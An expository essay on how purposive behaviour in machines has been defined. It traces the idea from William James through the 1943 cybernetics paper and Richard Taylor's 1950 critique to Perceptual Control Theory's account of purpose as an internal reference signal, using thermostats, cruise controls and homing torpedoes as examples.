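# Purposiveness in Designed Machines and Its Definition in Perceptual Control Theory

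## Purpose, function and control: the notions needed

A thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off again once the room has warmed. On a windy night it runs the boiler for hours and on a mild one hardly at all, but either way the room stays at about 20 °C. People say that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 °C, or is trying to keep it there, because its behaviour is purposive. A thing is purposive if it varies its actions to bring about or keep a particular result. Animals and people are the obvious cases, but many machines also fit the description, including cruise controls, autopilots and homing missiles. Perceptual Control Theory (PCT), a theory of behaviour that the physicist and engineer William T. Powers developed from the 1950s on, gives one of the more definite accounts of what these machines have in common with living things. In PCT,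 a purpose is a signal inside the system that specifies what the system is to sense.

Someone who says that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 °C could be making any of three claims. The first is only that the thermostat behaves purposively, meaning that it adjusts the heating so that the room ends up at 20 °C whatever the weather. The second is that this purpose is the thermostat's own, and not just that of whoever turned the dial. The third is that the thermostat has something like a desire, an inner state that is about the room's temperature in the way that a person's wish for a warm room is about the room. Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality, and a system whose states have it is, broadly speaking, an intentional system. A person could consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two.

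On the third question, the computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. He added that such ascriptions are most straightforward for thermostats and most useful for things whose structure nobody knows well. One can trace a thermostat's wiring, so saying that it "wants" something adds little. The metaphysician Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), also counts thermostats, at least arguably, as goal-directed systems, along with houseplants and people. But he does not think that when scientists explain things by their functions, they imply that every goal-directed system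 is a purposeful agent.

### Function, purposive behaviour and intention

A hammer's function is to drive nails, because people make and use hammers for that job. But the hammer does nothing to ensure that the nail goes in. If the nail bends, the carpenter changes the angle of the blow or starts again with another nail. A thermostat also has a function, which its makers gave it, but its operation changes with circumstances so that the room stays near 20 °C. The person who turns the dial has an intention, which is to make the room warmer. An intention is different from intentionality, which beliefs and sentences also have.

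A thing can have a function without performing it. Tugby points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Similarly, a thermostat that has a jammed switch or is still in its box has the function of regulating temperature, though it is not behaving purposively. The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), remarks that a description of a roulette table would be incomplete if it left out that people designed the table to produce random numbers. The table therefore has a function, but its behaviour is not purposive even when it fulfils that function.

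In ordinary language, "purpose" covers both function and control. Von Glasersfeld separates its senses with a distinction he takes from the cybernetician Gordon Pask, using the example of someone who is tired of buying matches and designs a cigarette lighter. Lighting cigarettes is the purpose *for* the lighter before it exists, and once it exists, in Pask's terms, it has that purpose *in* it. An archaeologist who later dug it up and got a flame from it might conclude that this was the purpose *of* the lighter. All three senses concern function, not control, since a lighter with a purpose "in" it in Pask's sense does nothing to counteract a gust of wind.

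Parts also have functions. Older thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, made of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the temperature changes. The strip's function is to gauge temperature, but by itself it only bends. Any purposiveness belongs to the thermostat connected to a working heater.

Intention is harder to define. McCarthy proposed calling a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. The person who turns the dial meets this criterion, because she would have left it alone if she had meant to save gas. The thermostat also meets it if its setting counts as an intention, because it would have left the boiler off if it had been set to 15 °C. But whether the setting counts as an intention is in dispute, and the criterion gives no way to decide.

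McCarthy recognized that conditionals of this kind depend on a theory. In his illustration, two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he would have. They can agree on this because both accept the same rough theory of skiing, in which one may change the knees and hold everything else fixed. Someone could also adopt a rough theory in which thermostats have intentions, and many sentences about what a thermostat "would have done" would be true in it, but one would still want a reason to adopt the theory.

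### Iron filings and Romeo

The classic description of purposive behaviour is William James's, from *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which the psychologist Gary Cziko retells in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*. When nothing is in the way, iron filings move straight to a magnet, and Romeo, who wants Juliet, goes straight to her. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and stay there, although the way round its edge is open. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident, but "with the lover it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change indefinitely. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which lodge under an upturned jar of water, and a frog in the same position, which explores until it finds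 its way down and round the rim.

The obstacle distinguishes the two cases, and psychologists later put obstacles into experiments. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of Edward Tolman's at Berkeley, trained rats to swim through a maze to get food. He then added a raised floor so that they had to wade. Wading feels different from swimming and takes different movements, so rats that had learned a sequence of movements should have had to relearn the maze. After a single run, they did as well wading to the same place as they had swimming to it.

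James took the choice of means to an end as the mark of mentality, and he used it to separate living things from sticks and stones. But a thermostat, which is no more alive than a stone, also varies its means to keep an end constant. If someone opens a window on a cold day, it runs the heating for longer. Its only means, however, is one switch. If the boiler breaks down, the switch stays closed and the room goes cold, even if there is an unused electric fire in the corner. In this respect the thermostat is much closer to James's iron filings, which stay pressed against the card between them and the magnet, than to his Romeo, who finds a way around the wall between him and Juliet. James's examples illustrate what to look for, but they do not establish how large a range of means a thing must have before its behaviour counts as purposive.

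### Why scientists distrusted purpose

Saying that Romeo climbs the wall in order to reach Juliet seems to explain his action by something that has not happened yet. Causes come before their effects, but here the later meeting seems to cause the climb. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, described how critics equate teleology (explanation by ends or goals) with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", which he called a species of superstition.

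Many psychologists removed purpose from their subject. In 1913 John B. Watson declared that psychology should concern itself only with publicly observable behaviour and its causes. B. F. Skinner later accepted that people feel purposes but denied that the feeling causes anything. He explained actions by the consequences of past actions instead. This left James's varying means unexplained. Skinner grouped together all the movements that have the same effect on the environment, such as pressing a lever. Cziko objects in *The Things We Do* that Skinner never explained why rewarding a rat for pressing with its right paw should lead it to press with its left paw or its nose.

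Biologists had further objections to talk of purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists four that Ernst Mayr identified: such talk seems to posit a special life force, to require backward causation, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to put minds where there are none. Nobody thinks a thermostat has a life force, and an electrician can trace its whole mechanism. The objection about minds still applies to some extent, but it bears on whether the thermostat is an intentional system, not on whether it behaves purposively.

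The remaining problem is backward causation. Purposive action doesn't require it, because a representation of the goal exists before the action and causes it. Von Glasersfeld considers someone who jogs for the sake of her health. She jogs because she already believes, from past experience, that jogging makes people healthier, and her future health plays no part in causing her to jog. Similarly, a prisoner who plots his escape already has some picture of life outside, even if he never gets out.

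Tugby reaches the same conclusion by a separate argument. Explaining something by its goal or function does not imply that the result ever occurs, and if it never occurs, there is no future event that could have acted backwards. This seems right, but it shows only that the explanation needs no backward cause and does not identify the forward one. Tugby grants that it remains difficult to say what it is for a thing to be directed now at a result that may never occur.

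The thermostat fits von Glasersfeld's answer fairly well. At six in the evening, when the room is at 16 °C, its setting already exists and has its effect then. If a window is stuck open, the room may never reach 20 °C, but the boiler still runs. However, the thermostat has only a value for the temperature and lacks the jogger's belief about what leads to what. An engineer knew that burning gas warms a room, and that knowledge is present in the machine only in how it is wired.

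### The parts of a control loop

Engineers call an arrangement like the thermostat and its heater a control system. "Control" has a narrow meaning here: keeping a variable at or near a specified value despite influences that would change it. In a heated room the controlled variable is the air temperature. The other parts have standard names:

- The **sensor** registers the temperature.
- The **reference** specifies the value that the sensed temperature is to have, in this case 20 °C.
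- The **comparison** sets the sensed temperature against the reference.
- The **error** is the difference that the comparison yields. At 18 °C the room is two degrees short.
- The **action** is what the error drives, here the running of the boiler. It changes the temperature that the sensor registers, and so closes the loop.
- A **disturbance** is anything else that pushes the temperature up or down, such as frost, an open window or a dozen guests.

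The parts are easier to see in a car's cruise control, an example from Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a later chapter of *The Things We Do*. When the driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles per hour, the system keeps an electrical signal that stands for that speed. The speedometer supplies a second signal for the actual speed, and the system compares the two. If the car is doing 70, the error is five miles per hour too fast, and the throttle closes until the signals match or very nearly match.

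The terms in the list name jobs, and one part can do more than one of them. In an old thermostat, turning the dial shifts the point at which a bending metal strip closes an electrical contact. The strip does the sensing and much of the comparing, and there is no separate signal for 20 °C. This matters for the claim that the goal is "represented" in the machine, because in the simplest machines the representation may be only the position of a screw.

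A control system needs no information about the disturbances it counteracts. The cruise control senses only speed, yet it can counteract hills, headwinds, a trailer, a leaking tyre or a fouled spark plug, because each of these changes the car's speed. Because a control system responds only to what it senses, it controls only that. If a lamp under a thermostat warms the sensor, the sensor's corner stays at 20 °C while the rest of the room goes cold.

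The action varies with every disturbance. Cziko points out that a driver who holds a constant speed can therefore predict how long the journey will take but not how much fuel it will use. Likewise, a householder can predict the indoor temperature in January but not the gas bill. A sensor, a switch and a boiler are enough to produce the constant end and varying means that James described.

Cause and effect form a loop in such a system. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, also from *The Things We Do*, Cziko recommends lifting the lid of a toilet tank to watch this happen. After a flush, the water level falls and a float falls with it, opening a valve. Water then comes in through the valve and raises the float, which closes the valve, so the valve's opening leads to its own closing. Engineers call this negative feedback because the effect works against the change that caused it. Positive feedback,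 in which the effect adds to the change, cannot hold anything steady by itself. An example is the howl that builds up when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker.

People built negative feedback devices long before they had a theory of them. Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, kept the flow in his water clock steady by holding the water in the supply vessel at a constant level, much as a toilet tank does. A letter of 1624 describes a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel that would keep its fire at any desired heat. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept a steam engine at constant speed with two metal balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and cut the steam, and when it slowed, they sank and let more in. The explicit link between such machines and the behaviour of animals and people came only in 1943, in a short paper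 by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. The idea of feedback has not settled the argument about purpose in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explicitly cybernetic accounts of biological teleology have fallen out of favour, though several of the newer accounts, which start from how an organism maintains its own organisation, build on them.

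## The cybernetic account of purposive machines and Richard Taylor's objections

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* how Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposive behaviour as narrowing the gap between how things are and how someone intends them to be. With Rosenblueth, they extended the idea to animals and people. In the seven-page paper, the three set out to classify behaviour and to restore purpose as a respectable scientific concept. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

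### A classification made from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed what they called the behaviouristic method, which studies any object only through its output and input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They left the object's structure and internal organisation to what they called functional study. A behaviouristic study of a thermostat would record that the window opened, the room cooled and the boiler came on, without examining the mechanism inside the thermostat.

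"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses a single classification for animals and machines, based on their outward behavior, which may be the same even though they have little in common inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, while the machines of 1943 were mostly metal. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones working side by side, whereas a television receiver of the time behaved like a single cone that scanned the scene very fast.

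"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defined "behaviour" as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew that this was too broad to be useful, so they narrowed it in steps.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. A torpedo with its own motor behaves actively.

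"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) divides active behaviour into random and purposive (the paper uses "purposeful"). Behaviour is purposive if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

They then divided purposive behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposive behaviour without feedback, because it is so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from eye to muscle and adjust it. They used "teleological" to mean only behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal keeps correcting its course.

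Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict one path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, and an archer has to predict more. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such orders of prediction their nervous systems can manage.

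The scheme in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" has a flaw. The paper allows for purposive behaviour without feedback, but also states that all purposive behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The philosopher of biology Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by supposing that some signal from the goal triggers every purposive act, while only some acts are corrected continuously. This works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for the paper's other example, a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object although the machine cannot sense light. The signal from the object reaches only the person who aims the machine. That makes the machine very like a gun, which the paper classifies as non-purposive.

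Still, comparing machines with animals led to a hypothesis about the brain that physiologists could test. Engineers knew that a badly damped machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot, turn back too far and swing ever more widely until it misses altogether. Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patient reaching for a pencil behaves this way. Rosenblueth replied that the condition was well known and often went with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The three therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposive movement.

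### The roulette wheel, the clock, the gun and the torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected as untenable the common opinion that every machine is purposive because people build machines for purposes. They gave three examples of machines that have functions but do not behave purposively. Makers design a roulette wheel precisely so that its behaviour has no goal. A clock's makers do have a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any particular final condition. A marksman may use a gun for a definite purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is "not intrinsic to the performance of the gun".

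They held that some machines are "intrinsically purposeful" and gave as an example a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. They noted that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" specifically for such machines.

The argument depends mainly on the word "intrinsic". A torpedo's purpose is intrinsic to it in that the torpedo itself corrects its course. Suppose a gunner and a torpedo crew both fire at a ship, and the ship turns. The shell continues toward where the gunner expected the ship to be, and only the gunner can correct the miss, by firing again. The torpedo turns to follow the ship without any further action by the crew.

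Nahas traces an older use of the word "purpose" to Aristotle and Kant. In that use, a purpose is intrinsic to a thing if it arises from the thing's own activity, as growth and survival do in an organism, and extrinsic if a maker or user gave it to the thing. By that standard the torpedo's purpose is as extrinsic as a knife's, because a navy chose it. This does not contradict the 1943 paper, whose use of the word concerns where the correcting takes place rather than where the goal came from. But a reader who confuses the two uses will conclude that the torpedo's purpose is its own, and the paper contains no argument for that. Nahas complains that cybernetics never made sense of the older distinction, and the complaint is fair for this paper. The target-seeking torpedo supports the claim that a machine can behave purposively, but leaves open whether the purpose belongs to the machine or to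 the navy.

The definition also depends on the phrase "may be interpreted", which made Rosenblueth and colleagues uneasy. They conceded that their definition was vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept of purpose because of how voluntary action works. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, and the movements follow without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. Stimulating the motor regions of the cortex produces movements but no voluntary act because, they argued, it triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation.

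This is a reasonable argument that people have purposes, but it depends on what a person is aware of and what happens in her cortex, and the behaviouristic method adopted on the paper's first page excludes both. The argument also does not apply to the torpedo, which performs no voluntary acts. For machines, the definition's only basis is that somebody may interpret them as having a goal.

### Taylor's critique

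Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) drew attention back to the 1943 paper, and the philosopher Richard Taylor, then at Brown University, wrote a critique of it, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. *Philosophy of Science* published the critique in October 1950, together with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor. Taylor (1950) called the 1943 paper highly original and provocative but criticized its definitions. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper.

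Taylor's objection to the definition of "behaviour" is the easiest to answer. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a static object exhibits behaviour whenever the things around it move. A lamp-post, for example, would exhibit behaviour whenever a car passed. This does follow from the definition, but it doesn't undermine the account of purposive behaviour, which is a kind of active behaviour. The lamp-post supplies no energy in the process, so its behaviour is not active and therefore not purposive.

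Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more damaging, because the whole definition of a goal depends on this word. He observed that his opponents used it only once and did not define it. In ordinary speech, he wrote, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In a stricter sense, they are correlated if one kind of thing constantly accompanies the other, as the two hands of a clock move together. He took his opponents to mean the looser sense, and added that the stricter one would not alter their argument.

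In the looser sense, nearly anything that comes to rest has reached a goal. A firework rocket is active because it carries its own fuel, and when it lands in a gutter, it reaches a definite spatial relation to another object. The definition therefore allows the gutter to be interpreted as the rocket's goal. The stricter sense doesn't help, because it would again count a clock as purposive. The hands of a good clock reach the top of the dial at noon every day, in constant correlation with an event.

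This objection defeats the definition of purposive behaviour in general, but the narrower class of behaviour controlled by feedback survives rather better. If a gust catches the rocket on its way to the gutter, the rocket does nothing to get back on course, whereas the torpedo turns when the ship turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that "teleological" became more precise when restricted in this way. They would have done better to define purpose by feedback from the start and accept that the snake's strike was not purposive.

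Taylor also restated the idea of negative feedback, suggesting that an object is under it when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly "to oppose whatever it is doing". He offered this as the same idea in other words, but it omits the goal. The 1943 wording includes a margin of error measured from "a relatively specific goal", and without that, negative feedback covers many things that just come to a balance. For example, a car with its throttle jammed in one position fits Taylor's restatement, because the faster it goes, the harder the air pushes back, and on a level road it settles at a steady speed. On a downhill stretch, however, it settles at a higher speed and has no mechanism to restore the old one, whereas a car on cruise control does.

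Taylor also objected to the statement that a system may reach a final condition. Whatever his grounds, the phrase fits some of the best examples badly. A torpedo's run ends, but a thermostat keeps holding the room at 20 °C. That temperature is also not an object or event with which the thermostat could be correlated in time or space. The authors wrote their definition with pursuit in mind, although most control systems do not pursue anything.

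Taylor's most searching objection is that it is hard for an observer to identify the goal of any inanimate sequence of events without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a torpedo hits a ship, the ship is holed, the torpedo is destroyed, its fuel stops burning, and some fish die. People would say that the goal was to hit the ship, but they already know what navies want. If hitting the ship is the goal because the builder wanted it, then the torpedo is no more "intrinsically" purposive than the gun.

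An observer can answer much of this objection by intervening, though not by watching a single run. If the torpedo changes course when the ship is moved but not when the fish are moved, the fish were never the goal. If it follows a noisy decoy towed past it, it seeks a source of noise, whatever the navy intended. Such a result would show that the builder's wishes do not determine the goal. Other results are harder to separate. Every hit also destroys the torpedo, so moving ships cannot show that it seeks the hit and not its own destruction. To separate the two, somebody would have to remove the explosive and see whether the torpedo still homed. Taylor was right that an observer's interpretation of one run cannot determine a goal, but it does not follow that only human purposes can.

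The same difficulty arises with the cerebellar patient, who has a goal but fails to reach it. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. Judged by the final condition he reaches, his goal might have been to wet his shirt. The physiologist knows the man is trying to drink because he has just asked him to.

### The pursuing car

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in 1950, without Bigelow, and widened their definition. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to include passive purposive behaviour, giving as examples a compass needle and a roulette wheel weighted with lead. The 1943 paper had used the roulette wheel as its model of purposelessness.

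This hardly seems an improvement. A compass needle that is pushed aside and released swings back to north, which looks a little like correction, but a needle blocked by a finger rests against it until the finger is removed. A definition that includes the compass loses James's contrast between the iron filings and Romeo, and Taylor is then right that it includes almost anything.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had a better argument, which Cziko put at the head of his chapter in *The Things We Do*. They imagined a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if suitable mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver.

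The pursuing car is a strong case for the claim that machines can behave purposively. If the car swerves after the man as he crosses the road, and turns round when he doubles back, a bystander who cannot see through the windscreen has excellent reason to say that the car is after him and to shout a warning. That reason is equally good whether or not the car has a driver. If the swerving is evidence of purposive behaviour when there is a driver, it is hard to see why it would not be evidence when there is none. Anyone who denies this has to say what the driver adds, beyond the fact that he is human.

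It is weaker as a defence of the 1943 definition, because the description already includes the purpose. The bystander sees a car following a man, but does not see that its purpose is to run him down. A driver who wanted to return a dropped wallet might make all the same turns and brake only in the last few metres, and one who wanted to frighten the man might swerve away at the end. Until then all three drivers behave alike, though they would go on to do different things. The same is true of three mechanisms that differ only in what they do when the man is two metres away. So even in their own example, the goal depends on facts about the car that its behaviour so far has not revealed.

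### Taylor's own conception

Rosenblueth and Wiener had also criticized Taylor for attacking their conception of purpose without offering one of his own. In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted this criticism as just but denied that the omission had weakened his objections. He then proposed that behaviour is purposive when the thing behaving desires some result and acts in a way that it believes will bring the result about. The philosopher C. J. Ducasse had proposed something similar in 1926.

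Neither the belief nor the desire has to be conscious. Taylor's example is a man who sits down on a chair that then gives way. Taylor thought we could credit him with a belief that the chair was sound, although the question had never crossed his mind.

This conception avoids two problems with the 1943 definition. First, it picks out one result among many as the purpose. The driver may both return the wallet and alarm the pedestrian, but he desires only to return the wallet. Second, it fits Taylor's passing observation that an agent need not watch her own behaviour to find out what her purpose is. If purpose were only a pattern in outward behaviour, she would have to watch for it as a bystander does.

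Taylor's conception of purpose can also handle goals that do not exist. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defined a goal as a relation to "another object or event" and described feedback as signals from the goal. But people search for things that are not there. A woman who searches her flat for keys that have fallen down a drain outside is behaving purposively, though no keys in the flat are sending her signals. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal object. It also arises for machines, since a target-seeking torpedo of the kind that circles until it detects something will circle in an empty sea. Under the 1943 definition, its behaviour there has no goal, because there is no ship for it to be related to, but it would acquire one if a ship sailed into range. Taylor's conception avoids the problem in the woman's case, because she can desire to find her keys and believe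 that they are under the sofa wherever they are.

Taylor's explanation of purpose in terms of desire and belief may not exclude machines. He evidently thought that feedback devices should not be called purposive. He accepted that many such self-correcting devices exist, and he cited a 1914 paper by Stevenson Smith that described many of them as cases of auto-adjustment without mentioning purpose. But he allowed beliefs to be tacit, which makes machines hard to exclude. The evidence that a man believed in his chair is that he sat down on it. By the same standard, a driverless car that turns left when the man it is chasing runs left could be said to believe tacitly that turning left will bring it closer to him. McCarthy later made a similar claim about thermostats. To grant beliefs to people but not to the car, Taylor needed a further account of what it takes to have beliefs. "Desire" and "belief"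 are also no clearer than the "purpose" he used them to explain.

Taylor also noticed that the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined a virtually identical thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam engine governor. Nahas adds that Wiener knew Perry from his student days at Harvard, and places both in an American tradition that looked for purpose in behaviour. But Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* begins with a provisional definition that includes a component missing from the 1943 paper, the agent's expectation. Under this definition, an action is purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. An expectation, like the belief that sends von Glasersfeld's jogger out running, exists before the result does.

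### What a definition from outward behaviour lacks

A woman looking for her keys and a torpedo searching an empty sea would each stop searching if a certain object turned up. This is true of them while they search, even if the object never turns up, but an observer cannot see it in their movements. Rosenblueth and colleagues place the goal in the outside world, where it may be missing. It has to be inside the system, in a form that can affect what the system does. Taylor places it there, as a desire, but a desire requires a mind, and nobody had shown that purpose requires one. Perceptual control theory (PCT) replaces the desire with a signal inside the system.

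The same change would also supply a cause for the behaviour. Cziko, in *The Things We Do*, credits the 1943 paper with explaining purposive behaviour by present causes that act in a circle. The paper itself is more guarded and calls purposiveness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas weighs several readings of this and thinks it most likely that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow assigned causes to functional study and purposes to behaviouristic study, so that the puzzle about future causes could not arise. Their definition therefore cannot explain why the torpedo turns. It turns because a signal from its sensors differs from what its steering mechanism has been built to bring about, and an engineer has to examine the mechanism inside to discover this.

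Outward behaviour is still the best evidence of purpose, provided that the observer disturbs the system instead of only watching it. A car with a jammed throttle and a car on cruise control behave alike on a level road, but when the road climbs, the first slows down and the second keeps its speed nearly constant. A definition therefore also has to state which variable the system keeps near a specified value, and against which influences, precisely enough for an experiment to prove it wrong. The criterion "may be interpreted as directed to a goal" can never be proved wrong, because someone could always interpret the behaviour that way.

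## Purpose as a reference signal: the definition in Perceptual Control Theory

In PCT, a perception is the signal that represents what a system senses, whether or not anyone is aware of it. The reference signal specifies the value the perception should have. Powers (1978) wrote in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." In this sense, the purpose of a driver who holds her car at 65 miles per hour is a signal in her nervous system that specifies what she should see on the speedometer, not the speed of the car or the journey ahead of her.

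The word "natural" restricts this 1978 sentence to organisms, which Powers contrasted with artificial control systems that have a setting for the user to turn. Read strictly, the sentence doesn't cover the cruise control. A short 1986 essay, "On Purpose", reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), drops the restriction. It describes purpose as "an inherent aspect of the organization known as a control system", and a cruise control has that organisation. A 1988 outline of control theory in the same volume applies the idea to a home thermostat. The thermostat's purposiveness shows in the steady temperature of the room, 68 °F by day and 62 °F by night, and not in the furnace's switching on and off. PCT authors disagree about how much it matters that someone outside the system chose the temperature.

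"On Purpose" also lists what Powers thought irrelevant to purpose: whether a thing can put its purpose into words, whether it is conscious, how complex it is, and where it stands on the evolutionary scale. The essay contains little direct argument for this list. It describes how organisms produce constant results by varying their actions, and it points to a mechanism that can produce such results. Consciousness and speech play no part in the mechanism, so they don't matter if purpose is whatever explains these results. Taylor would have rejected that premise, because he took purpose to consist of desire and belief. Powers had the advantage that he could show people a working example.

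He went further than his definition allows when he added that life is purposive at every level, down to the enzymes that repair DNA. The definition requires a sensor, a reference and a comparison between them, and the essay doesn't identify any of these in an enzyme.

The essay's best argument for the definition concerns rewards. A parent may get good behaviour from a child by promising a spoonful of chocolate syrup, but a spoonful of vinegar or water would not work. The syrup works because the child wants it and behaves in whatever way will make the parent produce it, not because of anything in the syrup itself. For Powers, what counts as a reward depends on a reference signal in the child, and a psychologist who leaves that signal out has to accept without explanation that syrup works and vinegar doesn't.

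In *Terminology of purposive behavior*, two posts to a mailing list on control theory, Powers (1993) applies the definition to a family of words. He thought that intention, goal, aim, desire and wish all refer to one concept, the selection of an outcome before it has occurred. The choice of word depends mostly on confidence. People say they intend an outcome when they are sure they can bring it about, call it an aim or a goal when something might overwhelm their efforts, and call it a hope or a wish when they have little confidence. They use "purpose" to explain an action, as when someone says that the purpose of pushing a machine across the grass is to mow the lawn.

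Confidence explains only some of how people use words such as "intention" and "wish". A darts player can intend to hit the bull's-eye while expecting to miss, and someone who wishes for rain may do nothing about it. If these words all refer to a reference signal and differ by the attitude of whoever has it, then a thermostat has a reference signal but no degree of confidence that would make its setting an intention rather than a wish. A person could therefore accept the PCT definition of purpose and still deny that thermostats intend anything.

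### Actions, controlled results and side effects

PCT takes its name from the claim that behaviour controls perception. A driver keeps her car in its lane by turning the steering wheel as the wind and the camber of the road change. If she controlled the wheel's angle instead, holding it constant, the car would soon be in the ditch, as Powers remarked. The car's position in the lane depends on the wheel, the wind and the road together, so she has to vary the wheel to keep that position constant as the other two change.

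Powers repaired gun-pointing control systems during the Second World War and later used one as an example of how such systems work. To someone leaning on the barrel of a well-made system, it feels set in concrete, because the motor opposes the push as soon as the barrel shifts by an amount too small to see or feel. This corrects a common picture in which someone pushes the barrel down, an error appears, and only then does the motor push the barrel back. The operator can swing the same barrel about by turning a knob between two fingers. The knob changes the reference signal, and the motor then works as hard to bring the barrel to the new position as it did to hold the old one.

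The posts of 1993 distinguish three things that are all called "behaviour". Powers uses "action" to mean an organism's immediate physical effect on its surroundings, such as the force of a hand on a steering wheel. The consequences of the action that the organism perceives and corrects are controlled, and the rest are side effects. In an example from *The Things We Do*, Jack reaches for the salt and knocks a glass of wine into his companion's lap. Getting the salt is the controlled result, and spilling the wine is a side effect. Similarly, when a cruise control opens the throttle on a hill, the added engine noise and heat are side effects.

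Most ordinary descriptions of behaviour name controlled results. "Picking up a pencil" describes what happens to the pencil. The movements differ each time, depending on where the hand starts, which way the pencil points and whether a book is lying on it.

Powers added that a consequence can repeat across varying circumstances only if something controls it. This is too strong, because a side effect of controlling something else can also repeat. The hum of a car's tyres depends on the car's speed and the road surface. On a uniform surface, a cruise control that keeps the speed constant over hills and through headwinds also keeps the hum constant, although it doesn't sense sound. An observer who only listened might well conclude that its purpose was to hold a note. But if the surface changes from asphalt to concrete, the note changes and the cruise control does nothing to restore it.

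### The steam gauge and Wiener's diagram

By the 1970s most psychologists who had heard of control theory saw it as a comparison between people and gadgets. Chapanis, the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists, had said in 1960 that whenever anyone used the word "model", he replaced it with "analogy". Powers listed this among the blunders that had kept cybernetics from changing psychology. He thought that engineers had modeled the machines on people. Servomechanisms took over a kind of task that only people and the higher animals had done before, and the engineers of the 1930s had to study a human controller to learn what their machines had to imitate.

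Powers's 1988 outline illustrates the reference signal with a man whose job is to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch. At 328 he turns a valve one way, and at 326 he turns it the other way. The gauge shows the current pressure but doesn't mark 327 as the target, so he must keep that figure in his head. An engineer who wants to replace him with a machine must supply the figure another way. In Powers's imaginary design, the sensor produces one volt for every ten pounds per square inch, and the engineer provides a second, steady voltage of 32.7 volts for comparison. That second voltage is the reference signal, and it replaces the man's idea of the right reading.

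The history is more complicated than this. Ktesibios's water clock and Watt's governor did jobs that an attendant could have done, but building them required no theory of how an attendant works. Building a machine that gets the same results as a boiler attendant also does not show how the attendant gets them. Powers's own experiments are better evidence that people work as control systems. People keeping a mark steady on a screen did so with a strength of control that could be measured.

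The other blunder that bears on the definition concerns a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. An arrow labelled "input" comes in from the left and meets a feedback arrow at a subtractor. The difference drives the rest of the system, which produces an "output" on the right. Psychologists and biologists naturally took the input to be a stimulus, something the organism sees or hears, but it is the reference signal. Engineers draw it as an input because the user of a machine sets it from outside, as a driver does when she presses the "set" button. According to Powers, the sensory inputs belong where the feedback path leaves the output, and the diagram doesn't show disturbances.

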